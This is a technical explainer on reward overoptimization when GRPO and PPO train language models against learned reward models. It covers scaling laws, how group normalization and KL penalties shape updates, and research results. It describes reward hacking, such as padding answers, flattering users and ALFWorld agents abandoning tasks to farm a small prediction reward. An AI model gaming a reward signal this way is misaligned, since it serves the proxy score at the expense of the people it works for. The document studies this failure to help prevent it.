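# Reward overoptimization when GRPO trains language models against learned reward models

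## What is reward overoptimization, and what is GRPO?

Reward overoptimization is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model's score on a learned measure of quality keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. It arises in the training of chat models because no program can check whether a summary or a letter of condolence is good. Developers instead collect judgments from people or other AI systems about which of two responses is better, and fit a neural network, the reward model, to those judgments. Then they train the language model (the policy, in reinforcement learning terms) to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

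The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes. The gold reward is a better measure that developers hold back from training, such as a larger reward model, a strong AI judge, a benchmark or a panel of people. Early in training, both usually rise. Overoptimization is the later stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward does not. Reward hacking refers to the particular behaviors that cause this divergence, such as padding an answer because the reward model scores long answers higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does badly on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized policy has really become better at earning proxy reward, but that reward does not fully match the goal.

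Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is an algorithm for training the policy, the last step of the procedure. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as an alternative to the older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), that needs fewer computing resources. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt, scores them all, and makes each more or less probable according to how its score compares with the others.

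### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A labeler sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a number $r$ and lets the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two numbers:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

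A gap of 0 means even odds. A gap of 1 means the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small linear layer on top, which reads the network's internal state at the last token and returns a single number. For each pair in the dataset, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, training minimizes

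$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, strongly when the network ranks the two in the wrong order and very little when it already ranks them correctly by a wide margin.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never compares responses to different prompts. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The preference data therefore determine only score differences within a prompt. If a reward model gives 4 to a poem and 2 to a tax answer, the data don't support the conclusion that the poem is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the early instruction-following model InstructGPT, partly addresses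 this by shifting the reward model before reinforcement learning so that the labelers' own demonstrations score 0 on average. Because the same shift applies to every prompt, each prompt's scores still have an arbitrary offset.

The size of the gap between two responses' scores on the same prompt does have a meaning, because under Bradley-Terry it determines the odds that one is preferred to the other. Its reliability depends on how well the reward model's scores match real preference rates, and this varies a good deal between reward models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) noted that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges, though its PPO runs still worked despite the variation.

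### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Tracking how quality falls during a training run requires a gold reward at many points, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a second reward model. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimized against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

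They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone: it draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. PPO changes the weights, and in nearly all of these runs it did so without any explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model. For both methods they measured drift by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the initial policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

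which averages, over the responses that the optimized policy writes, how much more probable they have become (in log terms, with nats as the unit). Best-of-n has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing the best of 1,000 samples costs about 6 nats.

Write $d$ for the square root of this divergence. The gold reward, counted from its value at the start, then followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

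$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Only the reinforcement learning curve has the logarithm. In both curves, $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ the eventual loss. This $\beta$ is a fitted constant that describes how badly a given reward model holds up under optimization. It is unrelated to the KL coefficient, the weight of the drift penalty, which the PPO and GRPO literature also calls $\beta$.

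The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, so the policy can drift a long way past the peak before it loses everything it gained.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked it at $n = 60{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 10 nats, where it still held. They say their reinforcement learning formula probably fails at small distances, since its slope is infinite at the origin. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of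 gold reward. The formula fit well, with half the error of a quadratic.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold score fell, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ barely changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

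Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing different optimizers, and this applies to any comparison of PPO with GRPO at equal KL. Best-of-n and PPO looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against proxy reward, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

They explain the shape using two of the standard variants of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for high noise, and the gold reward rises by only a fixed fraction of the proxy's rise, equal to the gold variance divided by the total variance. Because the gold reward still keeps rising with the proxy, this simple kind of noise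 can explain a disappointing gain but not a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to the policy leaving the range of responses on which the reward model was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The gold model is also a network trained on human preferences, with the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. Any mistakes they share would not show up as a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues list this kind of correlation among the reasons their results might not transfer to real human judgment.

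They also left open how the amount of preference data enters the law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply an answer. In a stylized model where gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$, they prove that no policy can gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data sit inside a logarithm. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore supports only about 0.7 nats of additional drift, and a KL budget that grows faster than that invites overoptimization.

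Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts. The predicted form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variance. They optimized by best-of-n and by tilting, which reweights the reference policy's responses toward high proxy reward, so the result concerns how much optimization a reward model can support and doesn't cover how any particular training algorithm reaches that point.

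### PPO and its critic

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT and in Gao's experiments. Like related algorithms, PPO raises or lowers the probability of each sampled token in proportion to a signed weight called the advantage. The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than expected, so PPO needs an estimate of the expected outcome.

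In PPO that source is the critic, also called the value model. It is an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts the remaining reward from an unfinished response. It is trained alongside the policy by regression on the rewards received. Generalized advantage estimation, a standard method, combines the rewards and the critic's predictions over several steps into an advantage for each token. The critic's task is difficult in language modeling because the reward model scores only the finished response, so the critic must learn the value of each of the hundreds of earlier tokens from a score given at the last one.

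For each token $t$ with advantage $A_t$, PPO then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the snapshot of the policy that produced the samples, and $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If the advantage is positive and $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, the expression is constant and its gradient for that token is zero. The same happens if the advantage is negative and $\rho_t$ is below $1-\varepsilon$. In all other cases the update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Taking the minimum makes the objective a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one, so moving a token's probability further past these limits does not improve the objective.

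Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each update, but not how far it moves over the whole of training. After thousands of small updates, the policy can end up far from where it started, in a region where the reward model is unreliable. The InstructGPT recipe therefore adds a KL penalty at every token, measured against a frozen starting model called the reference policy. The penalty's stated purpose is to reduce overoptimization of the reward model.

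### GRPO, step by step

GRPO drops the critic and gets its expectations from the group. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt $x$ and sample $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the current snapshot of the policy.
2. Run the reward model on each response, which gives scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean score and divide by its standard deviation. Every token of response $i$ receives the result as its advantage:

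$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Update the policy with PPO's clipped expression, using these advantages.
5. In the same update, penalize drift from the reference policy, with the KL coefficient $\beta$ as the weight.

Put together, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

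where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The penalty sits in the loss itself, whereas PPO usually takes it out of the reward before computing advantages.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero and depend only on how the responses compare with each other, not on their absolute quality. GRPO therefore makes the best response more likely even when all $G$ responses are poor, and makes the worst less likely even when all are excellent.

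*DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a natural match for reward models, which are also trained on comparisons between responses to the same question. This reasoning holds for subtracting the group mean, which removes exactly the arbitrary per-prompt offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined and that PPO's critic would have to learn. It does not extend to dividing by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the gaps within the group even though the preference data constrain it.

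DeepSeek first ran GRPO with learned reward models. Many readers associate it only with verifiers, which are programs that check answers, because it later became the usual choice for training reasoning models on mathematics and code. DeepSeek built the reward models' training set following an earlier method that needs no human annotation, and based the labels on whether answers were correct. The reward models could therefore make mistakes, like any learned network, but they were trained to approximate a correctness check rather than human preferences.

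DeepSeek's researchers trained the reward model from their 7-billion-parameter base model. They then applied GRPO to the instruction-tuned version of the base model, using about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two standard sets of school and competition math problems. They sampled 64 responses per question, capped each at 1,024 tokens, and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

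In that recipe, the policy took a single update after each round of sampling. At that update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are identical, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. The reward therefore affects the update only through the normalized advantage, scaled by the length factor $1/|y_i|$.

DeepSeek also tried two variants. In process supervision, the reward model scores each step of a solution, the algorithm normalizes all the step scores in the group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it. In iterative GRPO, the researchers kept training the reward model on fresh samples from the improving policy, mixed with 10% of older data, and reset the reference policy to the current one. They updated the reward model because, as the policy changes, the old one may no longer be good enough to supervise it. Two rounds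 improved results markedly, with the larger gain in the first. *DeepSeekMath* also concedes that algorithms of this family treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although no one can guarantee that it is.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed the variant that serves as the natural point of comparison for everything about normalization. Their Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") deletes two terms from the objective. One is the factor $1/|y_i|$, which they blame for lengthening wrong answers. The other is the division by the standard deviation, which leaves the mean-centered advantage:

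$$\tilde{A}_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

The formula is close to that of an older method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each response with the average of the other responses in its group. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantage equals the mean-centered one multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. With 64 responses per group, the difference is under 2%, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

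Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They set the KL coefficient to zero, reasoning that a rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the policy drifts, whereas a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. Their experiments are good evidence about GRPO with verifiers, but they did not test the mean-centered advantage with a reward model that a policy could exploit.

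Suppose four responses to one prompt get reward model scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1, and four responses to another get 1.2, 1, 1 and 0.8. GRPO subtracts each group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation, which gives both groups advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Without the division, the advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2 for the first prompt and 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2 for the second. If score differences are read as Bradley-Terry log-odds, the best response would be preferred to the worst about 98% of the time in the first group and about 60% of the time in the second.

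## What does dividing by the group's spread do to a flawed reward?

GRPO's advantages stay the same if every score in a group rises by the same amount or if every score doubles, as Vojnovic and Yun point out in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025). Subtracting the group's mean cancels the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in scale.

A group of responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.87, which gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. A group with scores of 6.00, 6.01, 6.02 and 6.05 has a mean of 6.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.0187, which gives the same advantages. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −2, −1, 0 and 3 for the first group and one hundredth as large for the second.

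Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages average 1 in any group whose scores differ at all. Four scores that differ only in the third decimal place therefore produce a full-strength update, while four identical scores produce none. Code adds a constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but that constant is usually far too small to matter here.

### The case that division speeds exploitation

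Early in training, some responses to a prompt answer the question and others misread it, so their scores can differ by several points. If the reward model also gives, say, 0.02 points extra for a warm opening line, that bonus is negligible by comparison. Later, the policy rarely misreads the question and its responses are about equally good, so the bonus alone determines the advantages. Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, a bonus of 0.02 then leads to the same update as a bonus of 2, and the policy can learn to write warm opening lines as quickly as it once learned to read the question.

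Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated this mechanism with language model agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent earned 10 points for completing its task and 0 for failing. It also earned a small reward whenever its predictions of what it would observe next became more accurate, and these rewards totaled at most 0.1 per episode. The tasks were hard, and often all four attempts in a group failed. In those groups, only the prediction rewards varied, and dividing by the group's spread produced advantages with magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division.

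Every run that kept both the prediction reward and the division by the group's spread collapsed. The agents drifted toward familiar situations, predicted their observations perfectly and stopped completing tasks. Cutting the prediction reward's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 made no difference, because the coefficient appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels. Removing only the division raised the 4-billion-parameter agent's final success rate from 1% to 51.6%, close to the 49.5% of an agent trained without the prediction reward.

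The prediction reward came from a hand-written rule, so this is evidence about the arithmetic of dividing by the spread, not about reward models. Reward models are closely parallel, though, because their scores for chat responses also combine large and small components. In a group of equally good responses, the large component is constant, as it is in a group of failed attempts.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, make the same argument about learned reward models in image generation. One reward model led the policy toward oversaturated colors and another toward unnaturally dark images, while the scores kept rising. They attribute this to an "illusory advantage", which arises when similar images get nearly identical scores and dividing by the group's spread magnifies the small differences.

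Dividing by the standard deviation gives a group with tightly clustered scores about the same weight as any other group, because the score gaps in the numerator shrink too. Their derivation is therefore misleading when it shows the gradient growing in proportion to one over the standard deviation. Their experiments also don't isolate the effect of the division. Their remedy replaces the scores with each image's win rate against the rest of its group, but still divides by the standard deviation.

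Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of dividing by the group's spread in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, using chat prompts and a Bradley-Terry reward model. Policies trained without the division won more comparisons before an AI judge. They treat each score as true usefulness plus noise. The division gives every prompt's scores the same variance, whether the original variance came from usefulness or noise. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when scores are noisy and close together.

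Division also changes how the gains and losses from a habit add up across prompts. Suppose complimenting the user raises the score by 0.05 on nineteen prompts out of twenty and lowers it by 3 on the twentieth, where the user has just described a death in the family. Each prompt has two responses that differ only in the compliment. With mean-centering alone, the advantage of complimenting is 0.025 on each of the nineteen prompts and −1.5 on the other, about −1.0 in total, so training discourages the habit. With division, the advantages become 1 on each of the nineteen and −1 on the other, a total of 18, so training encourages it. The policy would learn to compliment everyone even though this lowers the average proxy reward. The reward model made only a tiny error on ordinary prompts and correctly gave the compliment a large penalty on the twentieth, but division gave both the same weight.

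*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related bias in models trained to state probabilities for uncertain outcomes, with the log-likelihood of the actual outcome as the reward. This reward is not itself flawed, since honest forecasts maximize it on average, but an overconfident forecast usually scores slightly higher than an honest one and occasionally scores far lower. GRPO overestimated the advantage of overconfident forecasts when it divided by the group's spread, and its estimates stayed roughly unbiased when it did not.

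### The case that it slows exploitation

Reward models can also fail by giving an enormous score to something absurd, and here the division protects the policy. Suppose $G-1$ responses share one score and the remaining response scores $D$ points higher. The outlier then lies $D(G-1)/G$ above the group mean, and the standard deviation is $D\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing one by the other cancels $D$:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{outlier}} = \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{others}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

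Dividing by the group's standard deviation caps a response's advantage at $\sqrt{G-1}$, because the advantages in a group must sum to zero and their squares must sum to $G$. If one of eight responses outscores seven tied ones, its advantage is 2.65 whether it leads by 1 point or by 1,000. With mean-centering alone, the 1,000-point lead would give an advantage of 875.

The cap on the advantage rises with the number of scores used to compute the standard deviation. DeepSeek's groups of 64 allow an advantage of up to 7.9. In Wang's experiments, the software pooled values from the steps of all four attempts, up to 200 in total, which raised the cap to about 14 and made the advantages of 5 to 9 possible. Wang's bound of $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pooled values applies to code that computes the standard deviation with $n-1$ in the denominator. Using that denominator lowers the cap for a group of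 eight from 2.65 to 2.47.

At $G = 2$, the higher-scoring response gets 1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap between their scores. Vojnovic and Yun show that training then maximizes the probability of outscoring a rival response, a goal already used by alignment methods built on pairwise comparisons. Methods that replace scores with ranks extend this idea to larger groups. In ordinary GRPO, the size of the gaps matters more as the group grows. In the limit of a very large group, the objective for a prompt is the expected score divided by the spread of the current policy's scores.

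Dividing by the spread can also suppress an exploit, the reverse of the compliment example. Suppose a glitch in the reward model adds 3 points for a phrase on one prompt in twenty, and the phrase lowers the score by 0.05 on all the others. Using it everywhere raises the average proxy reward, so mean-centered training favors it. With the division, the nineteen small losses outweigh the one large gain, so training suppresses the phrase.

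The cap limits how much one sampled response can affect one update, but over a long run the policy can sample the same exploit thousands of times. Suppose $k$ of the eight responses use the exploit and receive the same score, while the rest share a lower score. Each exploiting response then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$, for a total of $\sqrt{k(8-k)}$. That total grows from 2.65 when one response uses the exploit to 4 when half of them do. It then falls, but reaches zero only when all eight use the exploit, by which point the policy has adopted it.

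An outlier also distorts the advantages of the other responses in its group. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to fix this by estimating how reliable each score is before normalizing. Suppose seven valid responses score 1 through 7. The one scoring 7 gets an advantage of 1.5. If a broken response scoring 100 joins the group, the mean rises from 4 to 16, the response scoring 7 gets −0.28, and the update makes the best valid response less likely. Subtracting the mean is enough to cause this reversal, so Dr. GRPO has the same problem. Dividing by the spread also shrinks the gap between the advantages of the best and worst valid responses from 3.0 to 0.19, so the update barely distinguishes them.

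### What remains after batch normalization and Adam

Both cases compare GRPO with a training loop that updates the policy using raw score differences, which few real loops do. PPO code commonly normalizes advantages too, but it divides them by their standard deviation across the whole batch. This steadies the overall scale without changing the relative sizes of advantages between prompts. The table treats the two example groups as one batch and subtracts each group's own mean throughout.

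| Scores | Divided by the group's spread | Mean-centered only | Divided by the batch's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | −2, −1, 0, 3 | −1.51, −0.76, 0, 2.27 |
| 6.00, 6.01, 6.02, 6.05 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 | −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.03 | −0.015, −0.008, 0, 0.023 |

Batch normalization still gives the bunched scores a hundredth of the weight of the spread-out ones, and only dividing by each group's own spread weights the two equally.

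The optimizer also rescales gradients. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. If every gradient becomes 100 times smaller, both quantities shrink by the same factor, so the step size stays the same except for the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Multiplying all advantages by the same number therefore changes almost nothing in the long run.

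Adam's rescaling undercuts much of the argument that dividing by the group's spread speeds exploitation. If scores bunch together on all prompts late in training, mean-centered gradients shrink, but Adam gradually scales the steps back up, and the warm opening line gets close to full weight even without division. Mean-centering protects the policy only while other prompts in the batch still have score differences large enough to outweigh the small ones. Adam does less to weaken the argument that division usefully caps the influence of outliers. Without division, a group with a 1,000-point outlier would dominate the direction of the batch's gradient however Adam scaled the total.

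Dividing by the group's spread mainly changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, and how much the reward counts relative to the KL penalty, whose gradient does not shrink when scores bunch together. Groups with an unusually wide spread lose weight relative to the rest of the batch, and groups with an unusually narrow spread gain it. Whether this speeds up exploitation depends on where the exploits are. The division favors an exploit that earns a little extra reward on almost every prompt and holds back one that earns a very large reward on a few.

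Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reach a compatible result for rewards of 0 and 1. Without the division, training maximizes the average probability $p$ of a correct answer. With it, in an idealized version with very large groups, training maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Both rise with $p$, so on a single prompt, maximizing one also maximizes the other. They can differ when training uses many prompts, because the division multiplies each prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This multiplier is about five times larger for a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time than for one it solves half the time. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either objective.

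Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, see a benefit in dividing by the group's spread, which they interpret as setting a separate step size for each prompt. In their analysis, which assumes a single correct answer per question, the objective for a prompt curves less where its rewards vary less, so larger steps are safe there. They trained on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's spread beat both no division and division by the batch's spread. The gain appeared in the middle of training, once the prompts' spreads had begun to differ. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they found no clear difference between the three.

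We can learn little about reward models from these results, for two reasons. First, the step-size argument assumes the reward is correct, and a large step that is safe for the proxy reward can still lower the gold reward. Second, the reweighting is mild when rewards are binary. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most about 1.5. With reward model scores the factor has no such limit, and in the table it is 100.

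In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation does more than reweight prompts, because the standard deviation comes from the same few responses as the advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates the effect for a reward that includes a bonus for diversity within the group. Training settles at a balance between two answers, and the division shifted that balance by up to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on group size. Trained 9-billion-parameter models ended up within 0.01 of the calculated values.

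### Errors of sign

Some mistakes of a reward model are out of reach for any normalization of this kind. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, approximate the effect of a small update on one response, considered in isolation, as

$$\log \pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x) \approx \eta\, A_i\, \big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big\|^2$$

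where $\eta$ is the step size. Neither the step size nor the squared norm can be negative, so the sign of the advantage alone decides whether the response becomes more or less likely. Dividing the advantage by a positive number changes how far the probability moves and never which way. If a padded, inaccurate answer scores above its group's mean, GRPO makes it more likely, and so does Dr. GRPO. Ono and colleagues start from the assumption that such flipped signs often cause reward hacking. They study them with mean-centered advantages, where no division is involved.

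They also propose a measure of how easily a sign could flip. It is the smallest change to the reward model's final linear layer that would reverse the sign,

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\|h_i - \bar{h}\|}$$

where $h_i$ is the reward model's internal representation of the response and $\bar{h}$ is the group's average. Among responses with equally distinct representations, a smaller score gap means a more fragile sign. Mean-centered advantages partly allow for this, since a response close to its group's mean gets little weight. The division preserves that allowance within a group but removes it between groups. A group whose signs could all flip after a slight retraining of the reward model gets as much weight as one whose signs are secure.

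If those fragile signs were wrong at random, the damage would be modest, because errors on some prompts would tend to cancel errors on others. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove a bound for random noise. With $K$ responses to a prompt, the variance of GRPO's gradient estimate is at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{V}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\|^2$$

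where $V$ is the variance of the rewards for that prompt and $\sigma^2$ is the part of it that comes from noise. A narrower spread raises this floor when the noise stays the same, but only up to a point: $V$ includes $\sigma^2$, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. For an ordinary reward model the bound is empty anyway. Such a model gives the same response the same score every time, which makes $\sigma^2$ zero. Its errors are a fixed function of the text.

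Reward errors that stay the same across prompts accumulate. If a reward model always favors warm opening lines, every group with otherwise equal responses pushes the policy toward them. One of Wang's control runs in ALFWorld separates this kind of error from random error. Wang replaced the prediction reward with a random one of the same variance, which the agents could not influence, and still divided by the group's spread. Success fell to 23.4%, less than half the normal rate, but the agents never stopped completing tasks altogether, whereas they did with the prediction reward, which they could learn to earn.

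## Where does the KL penalty act in PPO and in GRPO?

When PPO trains a chat model, the KL penalty is part of the reward. In a response of $T$ tokens, token $t$ earns

$$r_t = \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big]$$

The first term adds the reward model's score only at the last token. Both probabilities in the penalty are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. PPO computes its advantages from these combined rewards. The training code treats the penalty and the score as constants and does not differentiate either one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes this kind of penalty as common practice.

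GRPO normalizes the reward model's scores without the KL penalty and adds the penalty to the loss, where the code differentiates it. This placement produces different gradients from PPO's and, at convergence, a different policy.

GRPO can't simply copy PPO's placement of the KL penalty. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that subtracting a penalty from each response's score before normalization would change the group's mean and standard deviation. It would also merge the penalties for individual tokens into one number for the whole response. If every answer in a group failed, dividing by the standard deviation would magnify the remaining KL differences, much as it magnified the prediction rewards in Wang's ALFWorld runs. Yao and colleagues predicted that this placement would distort training, and their runs on math problems collapsed when they used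 it.

### Three estimators of one divergence

Computing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so training code estimates it from the tokens that the policy happened to sample. Write $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the ratio of a sampled token's two probabilities. John Schulman, who led the work on PPO, compared three estimators in a 2020 blog post:

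$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The average of $k_1$ over many samples is the true divergence, but a single sample can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative and varies less, but its average differs slightly from the true value. GRPO uses $k_3$, which adds $u-1$ to $k_1 = -\log u$, where $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. When samples come from the policy, the added term averages zero because $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$, so $k_3$ also averages to the true divergence. It is never negative because $\log u$ never exceeds $u-1$.

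The low noise of $k_3$ depends on the two distributions being close. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the Dr. GRPO team) drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution and estimated its KL divergence from a much wider one. The true value was 1.13. In four repetitions, $k_1$ rounded to 1.13 every time, while $k_3$ ranged from 0.66 to 0.98.

### What each estimator does to the policy

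The KL penalty affects the policy only through its gradient. An estimator can measure the divergence accurately, which is useful for plotting a training run, and still have a useless gradient. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), differentiating a KL estimate as a loss does not usually give the right estimate of the KL gradient.

The right gradient follows from the product rule:

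$$\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+1\Big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\Big]$$

The 1 drops out because probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. Each sample thus contributes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ times a multiplier, here $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, or $-\log u$. When the multiplier is positive, the penalty lowers the sampled token's probability.

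For any estimator $k$ that depends on the policy, the gradient of its average has two parts. One comes from $k$ changing while the samples stay fixed, and the other from the samples changing while $k$ stays fixed. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that each placement supplies only one of them. A penalty in the loss supplies $\nabla k$, because automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. A penalty in the reward supplies $k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. This gives the multipliers directly:

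- $k_1$ in the reward has the multiplier $-\log u$, which is correct.
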